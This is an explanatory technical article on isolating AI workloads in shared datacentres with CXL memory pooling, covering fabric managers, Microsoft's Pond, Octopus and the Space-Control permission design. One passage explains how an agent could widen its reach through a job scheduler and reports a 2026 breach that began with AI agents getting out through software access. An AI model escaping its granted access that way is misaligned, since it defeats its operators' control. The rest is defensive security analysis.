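# Isolating AI workloads in shared datacentres with pooled computing and memory

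## How a datacentre pools its hardware, and what isolation means

Disaggregation means separating a datacentre's processors, accelerators, memory and storage into units that the operator can assign to servers independently. Accelerators are chips for heavy parallel computation. In AI work they are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The operator keeps a pool of each kind of hardware for several servers to share, and a fabric of links and switches connects the parts. Isolation means keeping each tenant, whether a customer, a team or a single workload, away from the other tenants' hardware and data, even though they all draw on the same pools.

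### From the single server to the fabric

In an ordinary server, the processor, memory and devices sit in one box. Memory modules connect to the processor through a parallel interface, DDR, while accelerators, network cards and drives connect through a serial one, PCI Express (PCIe). A single operating system or hypervisor (software that divides a machine into virtual ones) runs the machine. Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger (2023), in *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect*, call the whole unit a host. Much of the isolation between two hosts comes from their physical separation. A program on one host cannot load a value directly from the other's memory because there is no direct connection to it. The program has to send a message over the network, and software on the other host has to reply.

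Self-contained servers also waste memory. Memory is called stranded when it sits idle on a server whose processor cores are all busy. A neighbouring server may be short of memory but cannot borrow it, so operators equip every machine for its worst case. Jain, Yeleswarapu and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Sharing with CXL*, attribute this waste to the tight coupling of processor and memory in present designs. In 2021, AMD researchers Sergey Blagodurov, Michael Ignatowski and Valentina Salapura described the alternative on the blog Computer Architecture Today, which is to move underused components to where they are needed, without buying a whole server each time.

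PCIe seems well suited to connecting processors to pooled memory because it moves more data per pin than DDR5. A sixteen-lane link at 32 gigatransfers a second moves 64 gigabytes a second in each direction over 64 signal pins, while DDR5 memory moves about 50 gigabytes a second over roughly 200. But PCIe lacks coherence, the guarantee that no processor or device keeps using a cached copy of data after another has changed the original, so a processor cannot treat memory on a PCIe device as its own cacheable memory. Compute Express Link (CXL), a standard that Intel gave to an industry consortium in 2019, adds coherence on top of PCIe's wiring. This lets a processor read and write memory outside its own server with ordinary load and store instructions.

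Pooling changes how hosts are isolated. A physical connection now exists between them, and the contents of certain tables in switches and memory devices keep them apart.

### Three protocols on one link

A CXL link carries three protocols. CXL.io is PCIe with a few additions. The host uses it to discover and configure devices, and devices use it for direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the processor handling each transfer. Every CXL device must support CXL.io. CXL.cache lets a device keep copies of the host's memory in its own cache, while the host tracks which data each cache holds. CXL.mem gives the host's processor access to memory on the device. A smart network card typically needs CXL.io and CXL.cache, a memory expander needs CXL.io and CXL.mem, and a GPU with its own memory uses all three.

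DMA is much older than CXL, and it has always weakened the isolation between programs on a server. The operating system keeps programs apart with page tables, which the processor checks on every memory access, but a device using DMA bypasses them. A faulty device, or a hostile program controlling one, could therefore read or overwrite the memory of any other program on the machine. To guard against this, hardware called the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) limits which memory addresses a device can reach by DMA. The block diagram in the CXL Consortium's *Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification* (2025) shows the IOMMU inside the host processor.

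CXL.cache complicates isolation because it works only with physical addresses, the real locations in memory. A device first requests an address translation and the associated access rights from the host, then stores the result in a small table. When the operating system later withdraws a permission, the host has to find the stored results and wait for each device to confirm that it has dropped them, so isolation now depends partly on the device's own hardware.

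The IOMMU protects a host's memory from devices. It cannot stop a second host from reading a block of pooled memory, because that host's request is an ordinary load over CXL.mem and never passes through the first host's IOMMU. Keeping hosts out of each other's pooled memory depends on the switch, the memory device and whoever configures them.

### One allocation, from request to release

A host may receive extra memory when a job needs more than it has. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CXL Device Hotplug*, the platform must set aside enough address space at boot for all the memory it may receive later, because it cannot enlarge that space afterwards.

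The request goes to a scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines and hardware. If the scheduler finds free capacity, it instructs the fabric manager, the software or firmware that controls which host may use which pooled device or memory range. The fabric manager may first have to divide the memory. CXL 2.0 lets it split one physical memory device into up to sixteen logical devices, built from blocks of, for example, 256 megabytes.

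The fabric manager then sends the switch a bind command, which Das Sharma and colleagues describe in detail. Its four values identify the switch, a virtual bridge (the connection as the host will find it), a physical port and, if the memory is a slice of a larger device, the logical device. The switch checks that the port is free, then changes its internal state. This change gives the host a route to the memory, which it did not have before. The switch then signals to the host that new hardware has arrived and reports back to the fabric manager.

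The host's operating system reads a description of the new device, picks a free range of physical addresses and programs a decoder, a hardware table that matches address ranges to devices. Programs can then use the memory like any other. Decoders along the path route each access by its address. In the scheme that the Linux kernel documentation's *CXL Driver Operation* describes, only the last decoder, at the device, translates the host's address into the device's own.

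Much of the isolation depends on how requests to a divided device are tagged. Each request needs a tag that identifies the logical device. The host leaves that field blank, and the switch fills it in based on the port through which the request arrived. An attacker who has taken over one host's operating system therefore cannot obtain a neighbour's memory by writing the tag of the neighbour's logical device into a request.

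The operating system or hypervisor sets up the mapping but takes no part in individual accesses, which makes them faster, according to the AMD researchers on Computer Architecture Today. Das Sharma and colleagues estimate that a read takes about 170 nanoseconds from memory on a direct CXL link and 250 through a switch, compared with less than 100 from the processor's own memory. The drawback is that if an error in a table allows an access that should be blocked, no software will catch it.

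To take the memory back, the fabric manager sends an unbind command. The command's options are to wait for the host to release the port, to request that the host remove the device and then wait, or to remove the device by force. Forced removal is for hosts that have broken down, or that belong to an outside customer who rents the whole machine and may not cooperate.

Newer memory devices, whose capacity can grow or shrink without a reset, follow much the same order, except that the host has more control over when memory is released. *DCD* (Su, 2026) is a set of proposed patches that would add support for these devices to Linux. If a release request arrives while a program is still using the memory, the host ignores it, and the fabric manager has to send it again once the program has finished. The version Su posted a month earlier, in May 2026, does not allow forced release at all. Su had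 tested the patches only in emulation, so this may change. But an operator who wants memory back from a misbehaving workload needs a way to take it without the host's cooperation, which the switch's forced unbind provides and these patches do not.

Releasing memory also leaves its contents in place, so the next owner can read them unless they are cleared first. Jain and colleagues raise this danger for shared memory that passes from one application to another, and suggest that hardware should overwrite the region with zeros before it is reassigned.

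### Expansion, pooling and sharing

"CXL memory" can mean three arrangements, with quite different consequences for isolation.

Memory expansion gives one host more memory over a direct link. The first generation of CXL, from 2019, allows only expansion. The added memory is outside the processor's DDR channels but still belongs to a single machine, and the host's operating system keeps its programs apart as before.

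In pooling, several hosts share a set of hardware, but each piece belongs to one host at a time. CXL 2.0 made this possible in 2020 for two to sixteen machines, using a single layer of switches. A memory device can be divided into slices that serve several hosts at once, while a GPU or network card goes whole to one host. Isolation guarantees that a host can reach only its own slices. Ownership can now change while the machines are running, so the guarantee has to hold through each handover.

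Sharing means that several hosts use the same piece of memory at the same time. CXL 3.0 added hardware support for this in 2022, together with fabrics of up to 4,096 endpoints. The memory device keeps a list of which hosts hold copies of which data, and before one host writes, the device signals the others to discard their copies. Under CXL 2.0, software has to do all of this, as Jain and colleagues point out. Coherence hardware keeps the copies consistent but doesn't control which hosts should have them. It also doesn't isolate hosts from each other within a shared region, because the region is meant to let one host read what another wrote.

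In December 2025, the CXL Consortium said that memory expansion was widely deployed, pooling was in promising trials, and sharing was still in development.

### The two parts of an AI workload, and its reach

Most of what people now call an AI workload has two parts, and they tend to run in different places.

One part is the model's own computation, which runs on accelerators. It needs fast access to the weights (the numbers that training produced) and to a cache of intermediate results for text the model has already processed. This part can spread onto a fabric. Su mentions LMCache, open-source software that manages these caches for servers running language models, as a possible user of the new memory devices.

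The other part is the code that an AI agent runs through tools. The model only produces text. A separate program reads that text, carries out any request in it to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page, and returns the result to the model as more text. The command usually runs on another machine, on an ordinary processor inside a container or virtual machine, and that machine has its own files, network connection and passwords.

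Isolating either the model's GPUs or the agent's tool machine does not necessarily isolate the other. An operator can put the GPUs into a partition, which is a set of devices on a fabric that can communicate only with each other. Even a partition that works perfectly has no effect on what the agent's commands do on the tool machine, which is outside it. Likewise, a tightly locked container for the agent's code does not protect the model's weights from another tenant on the same fabric.

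A workload's reach is everything it can read, change or cause to happen. It can address hardware through the loads and stores that the decoders accept, the DMA that the IOMMU allows and the packets that the network delivers. It can also send requests to any service that will act on its behalf.

An agent with no access to the fabric manager can still cause it to bind memory if the agent has permission to submit jobs to the scheduler. When the agent submits a job that needs more memory, the scheduler approves it, the fabric manager binds the memory, and the host running the job gains a route to hardware it could not reach before. Every check has worked as intended. Whether this is harmless depends on what the scheduler grants and to whom, and no decoder holds that information. Requests can also chain. If the scheduler can call a storage service, the agent may be able to use some of that service's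 functions through the scheduler. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began with AI agents that got out through software access of this general kind.

A workload's reach includes both what it can address and what it can request. In principle, an operator can read the tables to list everything the workload can address. No comparable list exists for what it can request, because that depends on how every service that handles its requests behaves.

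### Five questions about a boundary

Five questions cover most of the differences between systems that pool hardware. A CXL memory pool serves as the example for each.

In a CXL pool, the fabric manager sets the boundary on the scheduler's instructions. Both belong to the management plane, which is the software and interfaces that configure the hardware. Workloads' data travels on paths that are logically distinct from the management plane but may share physical links with it. Moore's *CXL Fabric Management* says the fabric manager can run in a switch's firmware, on a host, or on a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that manages a server. Its commands can travel over the CXL link itself or over a side channel such as a serial line. Anyone who can issue bind commands can change every boundary in the pool. If the fabric manager runs on a host that also runs tenants'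 work, it is exposed to any tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine there. A separate controller with its own command path removes that particular route, but adds another computer to secure.

Here, the switch's state and the decoders enforce isolation on every access. Jain and colleagues describe a design that instead maps the whole physical address space into every host as soon as a CXL device joins the system, to avoid a reset when memory moves. The hypervisor or the fabric manager must then prevent hosts from accessing each other's memory. A mistake in that layer exposes far more than it would if unused routes did not exist, because every host already has a route to the whole address space.

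CXL's permissions apply to whole hosts. *Space-Control* (2026), which proposes finer control of shared memory, objects that the fabric can only admit or refuse a host, and that separation between programs inside the host depends on that host's page tables, which have no meaning to other hosts. Host-level permissions may be enough when every host in the pool serves one tenant, but they are too coarse when a host runs many tenants and only one of them should see a shared region.

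A tenant's **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for an isolation guarantee to hold, so it depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee is that host B cannot read host A's slice of a pool, the trusted computing base includes the fabric manager and everyone able to command it, the switch, the memory device that keeps the slices apart, and whatever clears memory between owners. It does not include host B's operating system, because of the tag that the switch adds. If the guarantee is instead that two programs on host A cannot read each other's data, it includes host A's operating system.

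Some engineers try to limit this trust. Su's patches treat data from the memory device as untrusted, check its sizes and ranges, and time out if a fabric manager starts adding memory but doesn't finish within 20 seconds. These checks protect the host from crashes and malformed messages, but the fabric manager remains in the trusted computing base because it can still detach a slice and bind it to someone else.

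Isolated tenants usually still share more hardware than the word "isolated" suggests. In Moore's example, two hosts each own a slice of one memory device and can treat it as dedicated memory, but their traffic shares a single physical link between the device and the switch. If one host floods the link, the other slows down. CXL 2.0 lets the device report how heavily loaded it is, and a host is supposed to respond by sending fewer requests. Das Sharma and colleagues also list bandwidth limits that the fabric manager can set for each slice. The first measure relies on the host causing the congestion to slow itself down. A tenant can therefore be well protected against a neighbour reading its data, while its speed still depends on that neighbour's restraint or on whether someone has set bandwidth limits.

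## A memory pool in which each block has one owner: Microsoft's Pond

Pond is a design for sharing memory among servers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *First-generation Memory Disaggregation for Cloud Platforms* (Li, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole design, from the memory controller to the software that places customers' virtual machines. Each block of pooled memory has at most one owner, and the controller checks that a host owns the block each time it reads or writes.

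### Why a cloud provider wants a pool

Azure's customers rent virtual machines with fixed amounts of processing and memory, so a server's leftover memory is stranded once all its processor cores are rented. Li and colleagues measured stranding in 100 Azure clusters over 75 days. It averaged 6% of memory in clusters with 75% of their cores rented, and over 10% in clusters with about 85% rented. At the 95th percentile, in busy periods, it reached 25%. Stranding is expensive because DRAM, the chips that serve as main memory, makes up about half the cost of an Azure server.

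Li and colleagues used records of real virtual machines to simulate how much DRAM a pool would save. With 16 processor sockets sharing a pool (a socket holds one processor, and Pond treats each as a separate host), Azure would need 7% less DRAM, which would cut the cost of its servers by 3.5%. This estimate assumes that pooled memory takes 222% as long to respond as a server's own memory. At 182%, Azure would need 9% less DRAM. Both DRAM savings are far below 25%, partly because the 25% describes the worst moments and partly because much of a virtual machine's memory has to stay local.

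Pond keeps some memory local because some programs run badly on slower memory. When Li and colleagues ran 158 workloads entirely from memory with an added delay, a quarter of them lost more than 20% of their performance. Pond therefore uses the pool for memory that virtual machines are unlikely to use. About half of Azure's virtual machines leave at least half of the memory they rent untouched, and a prediction model estimates the untouched share for each new machine. The hypervisor supplies roughly that share from the pool as a separate memory region, which the virtual machine's operating system normally uses only after local memory runs out. If the model predicts that a program will tolerate the delay, the program runs entirely from the pool.

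The scheduler must make this choice before the virtual machine starts. Azure lets network cards and other devices exchange data with a virtual machine by DMA, without involving the hypervisor each time, which requires all of the machine's memory to stay at fixed addresses. To correct a bad prediction, Azure has to temporarily turn off this direct access and move the running machine to a different allocation.

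### The owner table

Pond's memory sits behind a controller chip with several CXL ports, and each host connects to the controller without a switch. The controller exposes its whole capacity to every host. At boot, each host reserves addresses for all of this memory but marks it as offline.

The Pool Manager, Pond's fabric manager, allocates the capacity in 1 GB slices. Smaller slices would waste less memory, but each slice needs its own entry in the host's decoder, which has few.

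The controller keeps a table with the owner of every slice. A terabyte of memory has 1,024 slices, and six bits are enough to identify one of 64 hosts, so the table takes up 1,024 × 6 = 6,144 bits, or 768 bytes. When a host sends a request, the controller uses the address to find the slice and checks whether that host owns it. The access goes ahead if it does and causes a fatal memory error if it doesn't.

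The check adds little time. In *Design Tradeoffs in CXL-Based Memory Pools for Public Cloud Platforms*, Berger, Ernst and colleagues (2023) estimate that a read from a pool shared by up to eight sockets takes 155 nanoseconds, including 15 for access control and routing data within the controller.

Unlike in a switched CXL pool, every host in Pond has a route to every slice from the start, and the table blocks each host from all slices but its own. A single wrong entry can open a slice to the wrong host. The design that Jain and colleagues describe carries the same risk, but Pond puts the check in the controller, where an attacker who has taken over a host's hypervisor cannot simply switch it off.

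### How a slice moves from one host to another

Suppose a virtual machine shuts down on one host and a second host needs its memory for a new virtual machine. The first host takes the old machine's slices offline, meaning its operating system stops using those addresses. The Pool Manager then rewrites the owner entries and sends an interrupt to the second host. A driver there reads which addresses are available and brings them online, and the hypervisor starts the new virtual machine.

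Adding memory takes microseconds per gigabyte, but releasing it takes 10 to 100 milliseconds per gigabyte, or about 1.3 to 13 seconds for a virtual machine with 128 GB. That is too slow when a customer is waiting for a machine to start, so the Pool Manager releases memory in the background and serves new machines from slices that are already free. In the simulations, 99.999% of virtual machine starts needed a release rate below 10 GB a second, which hosts can manage even at the slowest measured speed.

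A host can release a one-gigabyte slice only when all of it is free, so one small allocation by the host's own software can delay the release. Pond avoids this by keeping pooled memory in an area where only the hypervisor may allocate.

An uncooperative host cannot keep its slices indefinitely, because the owner table is in the controller. Li and colleagues rely on this to reallocate a failed processor's memory to other hosts. An operator could use the same mechanism to take memory from a misbehaving workload, but the workload's next access to a lost slice would cause a fatal error.

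Li and colleagues don't specify a step that clears a slice's old contents between owners, and they point out that CXL 2.0 doesn't define how memory should pass from one host to another. Hypervisors commonly overwrite memory with zeros before giving it to a new virtual machine, and Azure's may do so here. But the confidentiality of the previous tenant's data would then depend on the new host's hypervisor, which can read the slice as soon as the host owns it. Clearing the slice before it changes owner would remove that dependence.

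Clearing would also take time. Zhong, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Octopus*, measured a write speed of 22.5 GiB a second over a CXL link to a two-port memory device. At that speed, a host needs about 40 milliseconds to overwrite one gigabyte, thousands of times longer than it takes to bring the memory online. The overwriting would have to happen during the background release, or the memory device would have to do it internally. Version 3.1 of the CXL standard has a flag for devices that clear memory on release. The Linux command that kernel developer Davidlohr Bueso documented in 2023 makes all user data on a device permanently unavailable, so that the device can be reused or scrapped. It can't clear one slice while other hosts are using the rest.

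### What the ownership check guarantees

The guarantee is strongest when one tenant has a whole host. If an AI workload takes over that host's operating system, it can request any address in the pool, but the controller rejects requests for addresses in other hosts' slices. Pond's trusted computing base is the same as that of a switched CXL pool, without the switch.

Most cloud hosts run virtual machines for many customers. The check protects these customers much less, because the owner table, like CXL's own permissions, distinguishes only between whole hosts. A workload that breaks out of its virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor can read every slice the host owns, including those used by other customers. Azure can prevent this by reserving a host for one tenant, but doing so gives up some of the flexibility that makes cloud servers cheap. Pond doesn't make the problem worse than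 it is on an ordinary server, where the hypervisor also has to keep customers apart.

The fatal error stops a wrong access from returning data, as a tenant with confidential data would want. But if a faulty hypervisor makes the access and the error brings down the whole host, every customer on that host loses its virtual machine.

Someone who controlled the Pool Manager could assign a slice to their own host while another tenant was still using it, and read its contents. The victim would get a fatal error at its next access, which might reveal the theft, but the attacker would already have the data. Pond connects the Pool Manager to the controllers and processors by a separate low-power management bus. This keeps its commands off the CXL links, but the bus also reaches the hosts, so the hardware on it must prevent any host from issuing commands as the Pool Manager.

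The Pool Manager is not involved in ordinary reads and writes. If it fails, virtual machines keep running and keep their memory, and only the reassignment of memory stops. A memory controller failure affects only the virtual machines with memory behind that controller, because Pond does not spread a host's data across several controllers.

Tenants also affect the pool without attacking anything, both through the machines they request and through how they use them, because the prediction model bases its decisions partly on how the same customer's earlier machines behaved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that customers may use memory they don't need so that they are given local memory. Customers who do this gain only faster memory, and the researchers expect any one customer to have little effect among millions.

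The published work does not test any of these guarantees, because the controller did not exist when Li and colleagues wrote. They emulated the pool on two-socket servers by switching off all the cores of one processor and letting the other use its memory. The extra distance raised the memory delay from 78 to 142 nanoseconds, which is realistic for a pool. They ran more than 3,500 experiments this way, and also tried four of Microsoft's own services on production machines. The experiments are good evidence about performance, but the emulated pool had only one host and no owner table, so they could not show whether a real controller would resist an attack or even apply the ownership rule correctly.

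### What operators have deployed since

Azure did not pool memory in 2022, and nor do the CXL machines it has announced since. In *Azure Mv4 at Ignite 2026* (2026), Microsoft presented a private preview of virtual machines with up to 8 TB of memory, some on the processor's own channels and some on CXL. Intel's Xeon 6 processors move data between the two kinds in hardware, so programs see a single address space. In Microsoft's tests on a large database, replacing half of the DRAM with CXL memory reduced performance by about 4%. An earlier preview for SAP's business software used the same technique. Both previews use CXL to expand one host's memory, with no second host connected to it. Zhong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also report that Azure uses CXL expansion in production.

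Microsoft researchers put the technologies in the same order. In *CXL in Cloud Practice* (2026), Berger, Kumar and colleagues argue that expansion is viable on today's hardware and that operators should make it robust first. They would next prototype "micro-pooling", so they still place pooling at the prototype stage four years after Pond. Selective sharing would follow as the technology matures.

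Meta has the largest deployment. Its system, Vistara, consists of a custom memory controller and the Linux software to manage it, and runs on millions of production servers, according to the CXL Consortium. *Scaling CXL® to Millions of Servers* (Gholkar and Maruf, 2026) describes a standard machine with 768 GB of local memory and 256 GB on CXL. The CXL memory consists of older DDR4 modules. DRAM lasts 10 to 14 years but servers are replaced after five to seven, so Meta can reuse the memory at 13% of the cost per gigabyte of local memory. Linux moves data that programs rarely use to the slower CXL memory and moves it back if they start using it again.

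This too is expansion, and Gholkar and Maruf call it that. Each server keeps its 256 GB, and the operating system is still responsible for separating the services running there. Meta is interested in capacity rather than speed. In the first generation of hardware that *Equilibria* (2026) covers, CXL provided 30 GB a second of bandwidth, compared with 300 GB a second from local memory.

The two largest reported uses of CXL memory therefore have no owner table, no slices that change hands and no Pool Manager for an attacker to target, so they provide no evidence about how well ownership checks work in practice. Its use in millions of servers shows that CXL memory is reliable enough for production, but the hosts in all these deployments are still physically separated.

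Vendors have hardware for pooling. Montage Technology, a chip maker, reported on the CXL Consortium's blog that it had demonstrated a memory controller that can serve several hosts and change their allocations while they run. Companies also sell CXL 2.0 switches, and *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (2026) covers their use in large pools for language models. These pools would hold the models' caches of intermediate results, which can exceed a single server's memory. Leftover contents matter a good deal here because the caches derive from users' conversations.

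### Larger pools from smaller devices

Li and colleagues imagined controllers that could serve 8 to 32 sockets, but Pond's successors have had to work with devices that have fewer ports. The multi-port devices now on sale have two ports, and four-port devices are prototypes. Zhong and colleagues estimate that an eight-port device would cost $2,650, compared with $510 for a four-port one.

Switches connect more hosts but are slow and expensive. On current servers, Zhong and colleagues measured 490 to 600 nanoseconds for a read through a switch, about twice what Das Sharma and colleagues had estimated. Berger, Ernst and colleagues calculated in 2023 that most pools built with switches would cost more than they saved. A read through a device with two or four ports takes 260 to 300 nanoseconds. That latency is close to the more pessimistic of Pond's two assumptions, so the 7% saving is the more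 credible figure for a pool of Pond's size.

Octopus, the design by Zhong and colleagues, builds a large pool from small devices by connecting each server to only some of them. Its standard version has 96 servers with eight CXL ports each and 192 memory devices with four ports each. The servers form six groups of 16, called islands. Each server uses five of its ports for devices within its island, arranged so that any two servers in the island share exactly one device. The other three ports connect to devices that link different islands. A server that needs more memory takes it from whichever of its eight devices has the most free.

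In simulations with Azure's records, this reduced memory needs by 16% and lowered total server cost by 3 to 5.4%, including the cost of the devices. The working prototype was much smaller, with three servers and three two-port devices. Like the Pond study, it tested performance but not resistance to attack.

The sparse wiring is meant to save money, but it also limits what a mistake can expose. In a fully connected Pond pool, a wrong entry in an owner table can open a slice to any host in the pool. In Octopus, each device is cabled to only four servers, so a wrong entry can expose a slice to three others at most. A server shares devices with the 15 others in its island and with no more than nine outside it. An attacker who takes over that server has no direct path to memory that belongs only to the remaining 71, whatever the tables contain. But the operator has to keep 192 devices correctly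 configured, and each still needs a check like Pond's to separate its four servers.

Octopus also drops Pond's rule of one owner per block for the buffers that servers use to exchange messages, which matters for isolation. Its islands exist to make these exchanges fast. One server writes into a buffer on a common device and the other reads it, so both need access to the same memory at once. A small request and its reply take 1.2 microseconds between two servers, compared with 3.8 over a fast conventional network.

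## Memory shared by several servers: CXL fabrics and Space-Control

Octopus lets two servers read and write the same buffer, but only if both have a cable to the same memory device. CXL 3.x extends this kind of sharing to one or a few racks, where any host on the fabric could use any of the shared memory. The fabric checks which host sent a request, but it cannot identify which program on that host made it. *Space-Control*, a design by researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, would add a check on the program.

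### Routing by port

CXL 2.0 allows only one layer of switches because, as Das Sharma and colleagues explain, a switch that routes by memory address needs a separate address map for every host. CXL 3.0 added port-based routing, which gives a 12-bit number to every port where a host or device joins the fabric, so a fabric can have at most 4,096 endpoints.

Haché's *Introduction to CXL Fabrics* traces a request through such a fabric. The host sends an address, as before. The switch at the host's edge of the fabric works out which port leads to that address and attaches the port's number. Switches further in read only this number, so they don't need the hosts' address maps.

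Memory on such a fabric, which CXL calls global fabric-attached memory, does not belong to any particular host. In Haché's example, more than 2,000 hosts use more than 2,000 memory devices. Hosts can place the same memory at different addresses of their own, and the device translates them all to one location. Distance adds delay, and Brewer and Kalyanasundharam (2022), in *CXL3 Fabric*, put a read from shared memory in the same rack at under 600 nanoseconds.

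### How the fabric checks a request

A request has to pass three checks. The host's page tables provide the first.

The second takes place at the host's edge port. A table in the switch divides the fabric's address space into segments of 64 GB to 8 TB and gives a destination port for each. If the host uses an address with no valid destination, the switch drops the request. Otherwise, it attaches one number for the destination and another for the port the request came from.

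The memory device makes the third check. It uses the source number to look up that host's address ranges, of which there can be up to eight, and the requested address must fall within exactly one of them. The device then looks up the block of memory at that address. Every block belongs to a memory group, and a second table lists the groups each host may use. Suppose hosts 1 and 2 share results in group 7. An attacker who has taken over host 3 can request the right address, but the switch marks the request as coming from host 3's port, and the device rejects it because group 7 is not on host 3's list.

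The fabric manager writes the device's group tables. The switch's tables are a little more exposed, because Brewer and Kalyanasundharam allow either the fabric manager or secure firmware on a host to set them up. If an attacker corrupted that firmware, the device would still perform its own check.

Both hardware checks also depend on a trustworthy switch. *Thoughts on Security for CXL 3.x GFAM Clusters with Embedded Compute* (Warner, 2023) warns that switches will probably include features for capturing data and might include others for generating arbitrary packets. Anyone who controlled such a switch could copy passing data, and perhaps send requests using another host's number.

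The checks are coarse. *How Flexible is CXL's Memory Protection?* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2023) points out that the smallest block a memory group can hide is 64 MB. Two hosts sharing a buffer of a few kilobytes must therefore open at least 64 MB to each other. A host also cannot pass its access on to another host directly. It has to ask the fabric manager to change the tables, and CXL 3.0 defined no interface for that request.

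### What CXL 4.0 changed

CXL 4.0, published in November 2025, does not change this scheme. In *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0*, Benavides and Wagh (2025) describe a doubled data rate of 128 gigatransfers a second, better ways to find and repair faulty memory, and bundled ports, which combine several links into one faster connection to an accelerator. Their subtitle mentions security improvements, but they describe no new control over who may use shared memory.

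With bundled ports, software also has to configure the IOMMU behind every link to present the same view of memory, because one port can use an address translation that another port in the bundle obtained.

In December 2025, the CXL Consortium listed 30 CXL 1.1 devices and 30 CXL 2.0 devices that had passed compliance testing. Memory sharing was still in development, so there was no production record by which to judge the access checks for fabric-attached memory.

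### One number for the whole host

Suppose two users run programs on host 3, and only one program has permission to analyse patient records in shared memory. Requests from both programs reach the memory device with the same source number, so the fabric treats them alike. Only host 3's page tables, which its operating system writes, keep the other program from accessing the records. An attacker who takes over the operating system can add the shared region to any program's page tables, and every check on the fabric will accept the resulting requests.

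Operating systems have the same power on an ordinary server, but an attacker who takes one over gets only that server's data. In a shared region, an attacker who takes over the operating system of any one host with access can also read what the other hosts have written and change data they are about to read.

Virtual machines have the same problem because, as Stark and colleagues found, the CXL specification doesn't mention virtualization. Commercial processors can shield a program from its operating system, but they can't yet let several such programs share protected memory. CXL's encryption protocol covers pooled memory but not shared memory.

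### An identity the operating system cannot forge

Space-Control is designed for scientific computing clusters, where many users run programs directly on the same hosts, without virtual machines. It assumes that the attacker controls the operating system, but that the processor chip, the CXL hardware, the fabric manager and the program with permission to use the shared memory can be trusted. Each host can have up to 127 protected processes (running programs).

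A protected process starts by getting a number from a new hardware unit in the processor, without the operating system's involvement. The hardware identifies the process by this number together with the address of its page tables. The process then proposes an entry for the permission table, which is kept in the shared memory itself, and names the range of memory it wants. The fabric manager decides whether to approve the entry. If it does, it computes a label:

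expected label = MAC(fabric manager's key; host, process number, page-table address, memory range)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value that nobody can compute without the secret key. The hardware unit on the host stores the label.

Processes take turns on a processor core, so the hardware has to identify the process again each time it resumes. The unit reads the current process number and page-table address and computes a label of its own:

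host label = MAC(host's key; page-table address, process number, counter)

The counter advances at every switch between processes, so an attacker cannot reuse an old label. The unit produces the label only when ordinary program code requests it, never when the operating system does, and erases it whenever the operating system takes over the core. The unit then compares the two labels. Their formulas use different keys and inputs, so the two values would never be equal, and anyone building the hardware would have to define what counts as a match.

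Once the process has passed, the processor writes its number into unused upper bits of the addresses it sends. A permission checker sits between the processor's last cache and the outgoing CXL link. For each load or store to shared memory, it finds the entry for the address and confirms that the process may use that address. It holds a store back until the permission arrives. To save time, it sends a load immediately but withholds the data from the program until the permission arrives. A hostile operating system can still put the shared region into another process's page tables, but the checker blocks that process's requests because they lack a valid number.

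The operating system also controls the process's ordinary local memory, so Space-Control encrypts it. Encryption stops the operating system from reading the data but not from overwriting it. If the operating system corrupts the local data, the process could write wrong results into the shared region with full permission.

To withdraw access, the fabric manager changes the table entry. CXL's coherence hardware then makes every host discard its cached copy of that entry, as it does for any shared data, and the fabric manager updates the label. Accesses already under way can still complete during a very short gap, which the researchers put at no more than two of these coherence messages. Revocation cannot recover anything the process has already read.

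All this adds to the trusted computing base. The fabric manager holds the key that every label depends on, so anyone who stole it could create valid permissions. Every host with access to the region also needs the new hardware, because each host's chip does the checking. If an operator admitted an older server without a checker, every program on it could reach the region, as programs can today.

### The size of the permission table

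A simple table would record what each process on each host may do with every page of memory. If 256 hosts, each running 128 processes, share 1 TiB of memory in 4 KiB pages, and each permission takes two bits, the table needs 256 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 bits, or 8 KiB, for each page. That is twice the size of the page, so the whole table would take up 2 TiB.

Space-Control uses one 64-byte entry for each range of memory, and a range can be any length from 4 KiB upwards. The table is largest when every 4 KiB page has its own entry. It then takes up 64 ÷ 4,096 = 1.56% of the memory, or 16 GiB for 1 TiB.

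Even in that worst case, the table is 128 times smaller than the simple one. Both have one record per page, but this table records less about each page. A 64-byte entry has 512 bits, too few to cover separately the 32,385 combinations of 255 hosts with 127 processes each. Instead, the entry holds one list of hosts and one list of process numbers.

This could affect isolation. Suppose process 5 on host A and process 9 on host B share a range, so the entry lists both hosts and both process numbers. If host A also has a protected process 9, with permission for some other range, nothing in the entry appears to exclude it from the shared one. The fabric manager's label includes the range, but the hardware compares labels when a process resumes, not at each access. Separate entries for each host would remove the ambiguity, but the table would then be larger than 1.56%.

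### What the simulation measured

Nobody has built the hardware. The four researchers tested the design in *CXL-ClusterSim* (2026), a simulator that three of them helped write. They simulated up to eight hosts, including the fabric manager, with 16 GiB of shared memory. The hosts ran standard graph programs, such as PageRank, which ranks the points in a network by their links, and triangle counting, which counts groups of three points that are all linked to each other. Each run covered four billion processor cycles, or one second of simulated time.

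The results depend heavily on how the permission table is divided and whether the checker caches recently used entries. The results table compares each configuration with the same system without permission checks.

| Permission table | Permission cache | Programs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for the whole region | None | Average of four, on one host | 7.3% |
| One entry for the whole region | None | Average of four, on eight hosts | 12.1% |
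| One entry per 4 KiB page | None | PageRank | 5.7% |
| One entry per 4 KiB page | None | Triangle counting | 3.8 times the baseline |
| One entry per 4 KiB page | 16 KiB | Graph programs overall | 3.3% |

The cache explains why the most fragmented table gives the lowest overall figure. Without a cache, the checker has to fetch even a single entry from distant memory again and again. With a fragmented table, it also has to search. The entries are sorted by address, so it looks at the middle one, discards half the table and repeats, which takes up to 24 steps for 16 GiB. Most searches begin with the same few entries, so a 2 KiB cache, which can hold 32 entries, was enough for the checker to find 99.9% of the entries it needed in it.

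Programs that jump around in memory slow down most because they access shared memory more often. In the eight-host test with a single entry, PageRank slowed by 0.6% and a program that finds connected groups slowed by 23.4%. Nearly all of the lost time was spent waiting for permissions to arrive.

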